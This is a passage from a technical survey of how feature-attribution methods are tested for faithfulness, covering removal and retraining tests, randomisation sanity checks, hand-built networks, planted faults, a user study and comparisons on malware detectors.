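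Removing features at random shows how large the problem is. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, tested attributions on three image datasets and three networks by setting pixels to 0 and measuring the fall in accuracy. They rescaled the fall so that removing everything counted as 1. The area over the curve was 0.762 for Grad-CAM and 0.763 for a random ranking, so by this measure Grad-CAM did no better than chance.

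Integrated gradients had the largest area over the curve, at 0.843, but its gap between least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first removal was only 0.394. The gap was 0.555 for Grad-CAM and about 0 for the random ranking. A likely reason is that removing pixels in the order given by a random ranking or a pixel-level gradient method scatters black dots over the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's order removes connected regions. Scattered dots disrupt an image network a great deal even when they cover nothing important.

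*ICE* therefore compares each explanation with random sets of words under the same kind of deletion, and reports confidence intervals. The comparison cancels out damage that any deletion would cause, and reveals explanations that do worse than random. But the random sets must be carefully matched to the explanation. In an image, random pixels are a poor control for a connected region of the same size.

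A further problem is that the test's filling can favour methods that use the same value as their baseline. Suppose a network computes

F = x₁ + 2(1 − x₂)

where 0 is a black pixel and 1 a white one. The first pixel is white and the second black, so the output is 3. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives (1, 0) and ranks x₁ first. With a mid-grey baseline it gives (½, 1) and ranks x₂ first.

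| Filling used in the test | Outputs, x₁ removed first | Outputs, x₂ removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Grey | 3, 2.5, 1.5 | 3, 2, 1.5 |

Removing x₁ first lowers the output faster when removed features are filled with black, and removing x₂ first lowers it faster when they are filled with grey. Each attribution scores better when the test uses the same baseline as the attribution. The result depends on whether the two share a definition of "absent", so it cannot show which definition is right.

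### Retraining the network

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest with a constant value in all the training and test images, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with blanked-out pixels, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar input. On several large image datasets, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking. The exceptions were SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

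These results come from retrained networks, but the attributions describe the original one. Suppose the original network outputs x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. The attribution (1, 0) is then correct. But after x₁ is removed from the data, a retrained network can use x₂ instead without losing accuracy, so ROAR would give this faithful attribution the worst possible result. The test measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain, which matters to someone choosing features for a new model but is weaker evidence about why an existing model made a decision.

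The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class to a retrained network. If a method blanks out exactly the outline of a bird, the new network can learn to recognise birds from the shape of the blank area. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since every method needs a new network at every level of removal.

### Filling gaps from their surroundings

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) addressed both leakage and the amount of computation with ROAD, in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. ROAD keeps the original network and fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The weights are typically 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves for all their values together. The filled region blends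 into the picture, so its outline is harder to detect.

Filling in the removed pixels this way may restore the information the test was meant to remove. A pixel in the middle of a clear blue sky gets its old colour back, apart from the noise. If the network relies on the blue, its output hardly changes, and an attribution that correctly highlighted the sky appears wrong.

Hsieh and colleagues checked for such effects with random rankings, which should give the same curve in both directions of removal. With a ROAD-style filling, the average gap between the curves was 0.088 on spectrograms (pictures of the frequencies in a sound), compared with 0.002 when they set values to 0. The gap was smaller on photographs and brain scans, at 0.022. These gaps are modest compared with those of the better methods, but an unbiased test would have none.

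### Filling gaps with a diffusion model

FUD, a method by Zhu and colleagues, fills in removed pixels with a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by gradually removing noise. It keeps the pixels the attribution ranks highest and generates the rest from noise. An attribution is good if the retained pixels keep the confidence of the network being explained high.

A realistic filling creates a new danger. A generator that sees a cat's body will probably paint a cat's face in the gap, and the classifier will then recognise the cat from the painted face. FUD counters this by moving each step in the direction

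∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)

The first term makes the image x more realistic, and the second makes it look less like the class y the classifier predicted. The second term comes from the classifier's gradient, which is unreliable on noise, so FUD leaves it out for roughly the first 5 per cent of steps.

Zhu and colleagues evaluated FUD with eleven attribution methods and 1,000 photographs. The resulting images were much harder for their detector to tell from ordinary ones, and its score fell from 0.897 to 0.686 for ResNet-50 and from 0.878 to 0.645 for an image transformer. The networks' confidence also fell more steadily as pixels disappeared. Integrated gradients on ResNet-50 scored 0.22 under insertion and deletion and 0.69 under FUD, on a scale where 1 means that every step lowers the confidence.

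Realistic images address much of the out-of-distribution objection, though the detector score of 0.686 is still above chance. Steadier curves are less convincing evidence, because the correct curve for the saturating function stays flat and then drops, and a test that made it smooth would misrepresent the function. A realistic image also doesn't guarantee a fair test. FUD deliberately pushes the filling away from the predicted class, so the fall in confidence combines the loss of the original pixels with the effect of this push. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the push would destabilise a test in which only unimportant pixels remained, so they use FUD only for tests that keep the important ones.

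FUD also takes a few seconds per image for each level of removal, whereas blacking out pixels is almost instantaneous. FUD needs a diffusion model suited to the data, and these are readily available for photographs but not for data such as lists of app permissions. Warnecke and colleagues' version of the removal test for security models changes the features directly.

### Replacing features with adversarial values

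Hsieh and colleagues proposed a filling that needs no generator. Their test, AIM (adversarial information masking), begins with an adversarial copy of the input, in which an attack has altered every feature within a fixed limit so as to make the network fail. The attack takes ten steps along the network's gradient. Hsieh and colleagues set the limit so that the complete copy reduces accuracy to about chance. They then copy only the selected features into the original:

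x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · x_adv

Here M is 1 for the features to replace and 0 for the others. They compared this filling with zeros and with a ROAD-style filling on nine datasets of images, sounds and EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The table gives the attribution method that performed best under each filling. "Absolute" means the ranking ignored whether a score was positive or negative.

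| Data and features | Zeros | ROAD-style filling | Adversarial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Smooth Grad-CAM++ |
| Sound, waveform | Integrated gradients, absolute | Integrated gradients, absolute | Gradient, absolute |
| Sound, spectrogram | SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad, absolute |
| EEG, electrodes | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad-Squared |
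| EEG, time windows | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input, absolute | SmoothGrad-Squared |
| EEG, frequencies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad | Gradient |

The method that scored best with adversarial filling was never the one that scored best with either of the other fillings. This hardly matters for images, because Smooth Grad-CAM++ beat Grad-CAM by only 0.728 to 0.724 in area over the curve. For spectrograms, the choice of filling would determine whether a researcher adopted or discarded the plain gradient. The gap between its two directions of removal was 0.657 with the ROAD-style filling, the largest of any method, but 0.003 with adversarial values, practically the same as for a random ranking.

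Hsieh and colleagues favor AIM for two reasons. Its gap for random rankings was generally closest to 0, and it ranked methods more consistently whether the most or the least relevant features were removed first. The correlation between those two rankings was highest with AIM in 30 of 48 combinations of data, network and feature type, with ROAD-style filling in 10, and with zeros in 8. On the large photograph collection ImageNet, however, ROAD-style filling was more consistent, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for AIM. With zeros, the correlations on ImageNet were between −0.62 and −0.31, so methods that ranked high under one removal order tended to rank low under the other.

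Consistent results are useful but can still be wrong, as Hsieh and colleagues accept. An adversarial value also differs from a missing one. The attack looks for changes that harm the prediction, so AIM measures which features can most easily be changed to mislead the network, and these may not be the features that produced the prediction. For the saturating function at (2, 1), changing each feature by less than 1 cannot lower the output, even though the two features produce all of it. The experiments also covered a limited range of models, with no transformers or language models.

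### Keeping the same number of words

Tests on language models have an additional problem, which Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified in a "soft" form of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Instead of removing the top words outright, the soft test treats each word's score sᵢ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping it. It sets the numbers that represent the other words to 0. Let D be the distance between the model's original probabilities for the next word and its probabilities after the change. Then

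soft sufficiency = max(0, D(all words removed) − D(words kept with probability sᵢ)) / D(all words removed)

soft comprehensiveness = D(words kept with probability 1 − sᵢ) / D(all words removed)

Higher values are better for both measures. Because the test uses the attribution scores themselves, it can distinguish attributions that rank the words identically. But the test keeps more words when a method assigns large scores, and the model's output naturally stays closer to the original when more of the text remains.

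On film reviews with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, random attribution scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients, a standard method. Random scores did better because they left an average of 80 words, compared with 18 for integrated gradients.

Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53, but with α = ½ they become 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. The scores stay in the same order, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the words. Repeating the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve, and the area under it is the final score.

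With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models Huang and Chan tested, but no method clearly led. On one model, DeepLIFT scored 0.505 and both integrated gradients and gradient times input scored 0.504, compared with 0.427 for random scores. The established methods did less well on comprehensiveness, where random scores on the same model averaged 0.779, ahead of raw attention weights at 0.768 and two methods that replace or blank out words. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduced in the same paper, scored highest at 0.919. They caution that its evenly spread scores suit this kind of test and may do less well when only the order of the top few words counts.

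Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the methods misidentify the most important words or whether the model needs the surrounding text to interpret them. Their control makes the comparison fairer, but a sentence with some words set to 0 is still unlike ordinary writing.

### How rankings vary between models

A recent comparison on biological models shows how much the choice of network matters. Before using LRP to study their cell-type models, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with other methods. They scored each method by the difference between the areas under the curves for removing the least relevant features first and removing the most relevant first. Two of the models, based on Pythia and Gemma2, read a cell's genes as a sentence, and the third, scGPT, also reads numerical activity levels. Attention rollout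 combines the attention weights of all layers.

| Model | LRP, attention held constant | LRP, AttnLRP rule | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Attention rollout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1.198 | 1.283 | 1.160 | −0.600 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.085 | 0.945 | 0.068 | −0.121 | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| scGPT (blood) | 4.948 | 5.140 | −1.576 | 0.268 | 0.885 | −0.008 |

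The areas are in units of each model's output, so they can be compared only within a row. LRP came first on all three models, though a different one of its two rules did better on Gemma2. Integrated gradients nearly matched LRP on Pythia but did little better than random on Gemma2. It did far worse than random on scGPT, where the output was damaged more when the genes it rated least relevant were removed first. Testing only on Pythia would not have revealed the poor results on the other two models.

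LRP's large lead on Gemma2 and scGPT is good evidence in its favour, but its lead on Pythia is small and so is weaker evidence. All these results come from one metric, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used to select the LRP rules for each model. The safest way to choose a method is to run the test on the network being explained, include random rankings, and check whether the same method still scores best when the replacement values and the direction of the test change. Even a method that passes may not help the people who read its scores, and only experiments with people can establish whether it does.

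### Changing features inside a language model

Researchers can also apply attributions to a network's internal features and check them by changing those features directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained a small classifier to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed SHAP values for 116 of the features.

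Each feature's effect was measured as the change in the language model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" when the feature was increased at the last token. SHAP scores correlated with the size of the effect at 0.279, which is weak but statistically significant. Their correlation with its direction was −0.157, which is not distinguishable from zero. SHAP could therefore give some indication of which features mattered, but not of whether increasing them made the model more positive or more negative. Integrated gradients performed about the same, with correlations of 0.278 for size and −0.046 for direction.

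Part of the failure may come from a mismatch between what the scores measure and what the experiment measured. In a second experiment with a linear classifier, the classifier's weights had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects, while average SHAP values had a correlation of −0.054. A weight describes the effect of increasing a feature, which is what the experiment measured. A SHAP value for a linear classifier is the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so its sign is the opposite of the weight's when the feature is below average. Averaging these values over many sentences can therefore cancel out the direction. SHAP values for individual sentences predicted direction better than the averages did, but only weakly, with correlations of about 0.1 among active features.

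The experiment also computes SHAP values for the small classifier but measures effects on the language model, which may use the features differently. The correlation could therefore be low even if SHAP explained the classifier perfectly. The experiment is better evidence against reading the classifier's SHAP values as effects on the language model than against SHAP itself.

The feature rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. The methods share much of their arithmetic, so they can make the same mistakes, and an analyst who gets similar scores from all three has little additional reason to believe them.

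## Testing attributions where the right answer is known

The results of removal tests depend on what researchers put in place of the removed inputs. In other tests, researchers avoid this problem by setting up the network or the data so that they know at least part of the correct attribution beforehand.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

An attribution that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, usually starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the attribution maps before and after. Second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.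 If a method produces the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot explain how the images relate to their labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. When the weights became random, the maps hardly changed for Guided Backpropagation or for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. Edges often lie on the object in the picture, so the maps look sensible even when the weights are random.

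Integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and their ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A linear model shows why attributions can look similar after the weights are randomized. Suppose the input is (0, 0, 5, 1) and the trained weights are (1, −2, 2, 3). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 10, 3). With random weights of (−3, 1, −1, 2), it gives (0, 0, −5, 2). The ranking by absolute size is the same because the input largely determines which scores can be large, but the sign of the third score has flipped. The two zeros are correct for both models if the baseline is zero, so part of the similarity is not a flaw in the method.

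### What the randomisation test measures

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined why two kinds of test disagree. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on tests that randomise a network's weights. But these methods clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers replaced the highest-scoring parts of images with blurred copies. The researchers attributed the conflict to the randomisation test, for two reasons.

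One is the measure of similarity. Researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. For patches A and B, it multiplies a comparison of their average values by

(2 · cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, their covariance is 0 and the result is close to 0, which counts as a large change. A method that produced pure noise would therefore do extremely well. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so their good results may partly reflect this.

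The other reason is that randomisation starts at the top, which leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a theorem that applies when one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. If the stronger group's contribution to a randomly weighted unit above is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is about 3 per cent or less.

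Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated with the original ones, and the LRP maps barely changed. A method whose maps had changed completely would have misrepresented the network. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but that researchers should not use it to rank methods that pass.

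*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the task. It used images containing two objects and trained separate networks to recognise one or the other. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave different maps for a random network. Guided Backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned, at least on simple tasks.

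Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) still has a weakness on larger networks. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) randomised the weights of VGG-16, a standard image network. They found that several methods that favour positive contributions were insensitive to its upper layers, including Guided Backpropagation, deep Taylor decomposition and one preset combination of LRP rules. LRP's epsilon rule was not in this group, so the result counts against particular LRP rules rather than the whole family.

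Later studies show how much the choice of similarity measure matters. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of an image transformer and compared the attribution maps from before and after for 28 images. The last column gives the overlap between the top tenth of patches in the two maps, which would be about 0.10 if the rankings were unrelated.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
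|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Token Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

RISE's maps look almost unchanged by cosine similarity after the network loses everything it had learned, because smooth maps with similar values everywhere have a high cosine similarity. The other two measures show that its ranking of patches changed completely, more than that of integrated gradients. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a conflict in the other direction. Randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 left maps from an LRP variant with a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. Either method could therefore pass or fail depending on which measure its developers report.

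A complementary test changes the network in a way that should leave the explanation unchanged. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a version in which researchers add a constant to every input and adjust the network to cancel it. For example, let F(x) = 2x and x = 1. Adding 1 to the input and changing the network to 2x − 2 keeps the output at 2. The gradient also stays at 2, but gradient times input rises from 2 to 4. Integrated gradients also rises to 4 if the baseline stays at 0, but it stays at 2 if the baseline moves to 1 along with the data.

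### Comparing maps with regions drawn by people

Researchers sometimes treat human annotations as the right answer. In the pointing game, annotators draw a box around the object in each photograph, and a method scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. *xAI-CV* (2025) lists this kind of comparison among the standard measures for attribution maps.

The box used in the pointing game shows where the object is, but the network may have used something else. If a network recognises birds by the sky behind them, a faithful map would highlight the sky and miss the box, so the pointing game measures plausibility. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) classify it in *AttributionLab* as a test of alignment with human intuition.

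Medical benchmarks have the same limitation, even though experts draw the regions. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared heatmaps for chest X-rays with radiologists' outlines and found that all seven methods they tested located disease less well than a human benchmark did. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) cites a medical imaging evaluation in which the best method highlighted the diagnostically relevant region with 41 per cent accuracy. These figures are useful to a hospital that wants heatmaps to show doctors where disease is. But a low score could come from a poor attribution method or from a network that relies on something outside the outline, such as a marker on the film.

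### Pictures that cannot affect the output

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) looked for a version of the localisation test that measures faithfulness. They began with the grid pointing game, an existing test that arranges pictures of different classes in a grid and uses the attribution method to explain the network's score for one class. The result is the share of positive attribution that falls on the picture of that class. In a 2 by 2 grid, a map that spreads attribution evenly gets 0.25, and a perfect one gets 1. This test doesn't need bounding boxes, but the network processes the whole grid, so a picture of one dog breed can raise the score for another. A map that highlights both dogs may then be faithful even though it gets less than 1.

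Their own test, DiFull, removes this possibility. The network processes each picture separately, and each picture has its own classifier at the end. The other three pictures cannot affect the explained picture's score, so any attribution they receive is wrong. Rao and colleagues placed another picture of the same class in the corner diagonally opposite the explained picture, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class. They generated 2,000 attributions per method on two image networks, using only pictures that the networks classified with at least 99 per cent confidence.

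How well a method does on such a grid depends largely on its formula. Suppose a unit in a late layer responds with 4 to a dog and 0 to anything else. The top-left and bottom-right pictures show dogs, and the network's output is the unit's response to the top-left picture alone.

| Method | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Share on the correct picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
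| Gradient times value | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| RISE, hiding whole pictures | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, which gives ¼, and multiplies every response by that average. It therefore also highlights the second dog. RISE gives each disconnected picture the average output, as it does with any feature that has no effect. Some methods also highlighted disconnected pictures in Rao and colleagues' experiments.

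Rao and colleagues also found that many earlier comparisons had been unfair. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of a network, while gradient methods explain all of it, which is harder. When they applied methods to the same layer, the differences between some of them nearly disappeared. Smoothing the maps from integrated gradients improved their localisation considerably, though the benefit depended on the network.

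DiFull can prove that an attribution is wrong, but a perfect score of 1 is weak evidence that it is right. A method that assigned random values only to pixels in the correct picture would also score 1, because the test does not establish which of those pixels mattered.

### A network built by hand

Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights themselves so that they would know the role of every pixel. They also showed that designing the data alone is not enough. They trained a network on images that each had one shape in the centre and another near the edge, and it classified the training images perfectly. When they showed it the shapes separately, it was right every time with the edge shapes but only half the time with the central ones. An attribution that highlighted both shapes would have matched the design of the data, but not what the network did.

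Their hand-built network, AttributionLab, identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels. It consists of ordinary parts, with 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. To recognise a particular whole number, such as a red value of 5, it first uses a unit that outputs 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise:

G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

Then ReLU(G₄(x) − G₅(x)) is 1 only when x is 5. The network recognises a colour by adding the outputs of three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, subtracting 2 and applying ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Each pixel of the chosen colour therefore raises that colour's final probability, and each pixel of a competing colour lowers it.

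Zhang and colleagues compared attributions with these known contributions using precision (the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (the extent to which the attribution covers those pixels). A method passed if its F₁ score, which combines the two, was at least 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Passed when signs were ignored, failed on positive and negative contributions separately |
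| LIME | Passed with two ways of grouping pixels, failed with a third |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Passed with the true background colour as baseline, failed with an incorrect baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Passed for positive contributions, compared with a blurred version of the right answer |

Integrated gradients passed with a baseline of (20, 20, 20), the dark grey background colour, and failed with black, (0, 0, 0). The two colours look almost the same to a person, but the network treats only the grey as empty, so the "right answer" already assumes that the grey means absence. A user of an ordinary trained network has no such background colour to rely on.

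Zhang and colleagues used the same network to test removal tests. They ranked attribution methods by the deletion score and by agreement with the known contributions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.61, but it fell to 0.47 when they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do. With the insertion score, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02. These drops are more direct evidence for the out-of-distribution objection to removal tests than unusual-looking images are.

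A method that fails on AttributionLab isn't reliable for every network, but it could still work on a trained one, which may operate quite differently from a pixel counter. The experiments also did not cover transformers.

### Planting faults in a model

Developers use attributions to find faults, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of fault and checked whether the attribution maps revealed them. Most of the tests used a network that distinguished birds from dogs.

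To create the first fault, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified pictures of the backgrounds alone with 97 per cent accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the wrong cue. They compared each method's maps with two versions of the right answer. The first put all relevance on the background. Most methods' maps had an SSIM of 0.44 to 0.70 with this version, but those from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad had less than 0.08. The second weighted the background by the method's own map for the background without the animal, and all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it.

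Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify the background cue. The first comparison supports this for most methods. The second comparison is weaker evidence because it partly compares a method with itself, and VarGrad scored highest on it despite almost failing the first.

The maps did less well on the other faults:

- Wrong labels: a network learned from data with 10 per cent of the labels flipped. Its maps for the mislabelled images were similar to those from a network that had learned the correct labels, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99.
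- Lost weights: methods that favour positive contributions did not reveal that the upper layers had become random.
- Unfamiliar inputs: pictures of clothing produced similar-looking maps from a network trained on clothing and from networks trained on other things. For most methods, the rankings of pixels were practically unrelated, so a computer could have noticed the difference more easily than a person.

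### Quality testers and faulty models

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal-classification models. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent had some experience of machine learning. For each model, they saw pictures of dogs, the model's predicted breeds and attribution maps. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. One model was sound, while the others had been trained on random labels, had lost their top layer, had learned to recognise breeds from the backgrounds of the pictures, or were given breeds that were not in their training data.

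The testers firmly rejected models that made obvious mistakes, usually because of the wrong breed names rather than the maps. The model that relied on backgrounds was the main test of the maps, because it could correctly label its pictures, which included the planted backgrounds.

| Map shown | Mean rating, sound model | Mean rating, model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
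| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the testers rated the faulty model well below the sound one, and most said that the map did not highlight what they expected. But some still recommended selling the faulty model. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. The type of map significantly affected the ratings of both models.

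The experiment had no group that judged the models without maps, so it cannot establish how much the maps helped. Testers might have become suspicious just from seeing a series of beagles in canyons. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with attribution maps, describes the study as showing a relatively weak benefit for spotting false cues. Adebayo and colleagues note that these testers could judge the predictions themselves because the dog breeds were familiar, and that people who cannot do so might rely on the maps more.

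The developer in such a test also benefits from knowing what to look for. A 2022 follow-up by Adebayo and colleagues examined the case where the user of the explanation did not know the planted cue. Attribution maps were ineffective at revealing it, especially when the cue, such as a blurred background, had no distinct location. The maps also sometimes made it look as if a model relied on a false cue when it did not. An investigator who trusted them could therefore miss a fault or spend time looking for one that did not exist.

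### Cues that nobody planted

Attributions have nevertheless exposed cues that researchers had not planted. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP on an image classifier and found that it recognised many horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. Researchers call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

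*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) applied AttnLRP to a transformer pretrained on EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The first task was detecting heartbeats, where the right answer is known because heartbeats leave the strongest trace in electrodes near the heart. In every run, AttnLRP concentrated relevance at the electrode nearest the heart, although the sign of the relevance sometimes flipped between runs.

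The main task was to tell whether a person was moving, or imagining moving, their left or right fist. Most of the trained networks did little better than chance on new people. Their relevance was concentrated around the eyes, probably because the experiment showed a marker on the left or right of a screen, so eye movements could reveal the answer. Two networks reached over 70 per cent accuracy, but even these relied on electrodes at the sides of the head, closer to brain regions linked with eye movements than to those for the hand.

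Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues tested this suspicion by training 20 new networks for each of three sets of electrodes:

| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 66.4% |
| All except ten suspected ones | 58.4% |
| Only the ten suspected ones | 63.5% |

The ten suspected electrodes were almost as useful as the full set, and removing them significantly reduced accuracy (p = 0.028). This is good evidence that LRP had located much of the useful information. It is weaker evidence that the information came from eye movements, because an electrode picks up signals from a wide area and the researchers chose the ten generously.

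Unlike the quality testers, they knew how the experiment worked, could recognise relevance near the eyes as suspicious, and could train new networks to check. Without such a check, a map can remain ambiguous even to experts. When the same model predicted how excited people felt in virtual reality, relevance appeared over a brain region involved in movement. This could reflect a bodily state of excitement or the thumb movements that participants used to report their feelings. The pattern was absent when the model predicted how positive participants felt, which they reported with the same thumb movements. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues therefore favour the first explanation, but present it only as a hypothesis for future studies.

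## Tests on malware detectors and other security models

Inputs to security models are harder to read than EEG recordings. The researchers who studied the EEG model knew what each electrode measured, so they could recognise relevance near the eyes as suspicious. A malware detector may process the raw bytes of a program or a long list of yes-or-no facts about it, and neither forms a picture that a heatmap can be laid over. One Android detector reads apps with more than 500,000 instructions, while an analyst typically looks at about ten features. The features also depend heavily on one another. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program to hide its contents, changes its byte counts, readable text and list of imported functions at once. Malware authors can also remove or imitate a feature once they learn that a detector relies on it.

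### Six methods on four networks

Warnecke and colleagues compared the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LRP with the epsilon rule, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA (the mixture of linear models designed for security data). They rebuilt four published systems:

| System | Task | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Detect Android malware | Permissions, function calls, network addresses and similar facts | 98.0% |
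| Mimicus+ | Detect malicious PDFs | 135 features, mostly of document structure | 99.4% |
| Damd | Detect Android malware | The app's full sequence of instructions | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Find vulnerable C and C++ code | Snippets of 50 tokens | 90.8% |

The systems date from 2017 and 2018. They have four to six layers and none is a transformer, so the results may not apply to current models.

The methods often disagreed. In one snippet with a buffer overflow, integrated gradients gave a memory-filling command a positive score for the warning, while LIME gave it a negative one. To choose between methods, Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria:

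- Descriptive accuracy: how fast the score for the predicted class falls as the highest-scoring features are removed.
- Sparsity: how few features receive a sizeable score.
- Ability to explain every input: whether the method ever returns an empty or meaningless result. They call this "completeness", but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up.
- Stability: whether repeated runs on the same input give the same top features.
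- Efficiency: whether explanations arrive without delaying an expert's work.
- Robustness: whether an opponent can detach the explanation from the prediction.

For descriptive accuracy, they set features to zero in Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replaced instructions in Damd with one that does nothing, and replaced tokens in VulDeePecker with lists of zeros. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where a lower value is better.

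| Method | Drebin+ | Damd | Mimicus+ | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.206 | 0.574 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.504 | 0.213 | 0.625 |
| Gradient | 0.472 | 0.858 | 0.213 | 0.856 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.919 | 0.257 | 0.571 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.983 | 0.405 | 0.764 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.565 | 0.869 |

Integrated gradients did best on three systems and practically tied with LIME on VulDeePecker. On Damd, only integrated gradients and LRP found instructions whose removal made much difference.

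### Whether the test favoured the winners

A removal test can favour attribution methods that represent absent features the same way it does, as the example with black and grey pixels showed. Integrated gradients often uses a baseline of zeros, which matches a test that sets features to zero. But LIME and SHAP also set features to zero when they alter inputs, so this match cannot explain why they did worse than integrated gradients. The plain gradient, which has no baseline, scored within 0.03 of integrated gradients on Drebin+ and within 0.01 on Mimicus+. A zero baseline could explain gaps that small. The much larger gap on Damd may arise partly because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, while the test removes whole instructions.

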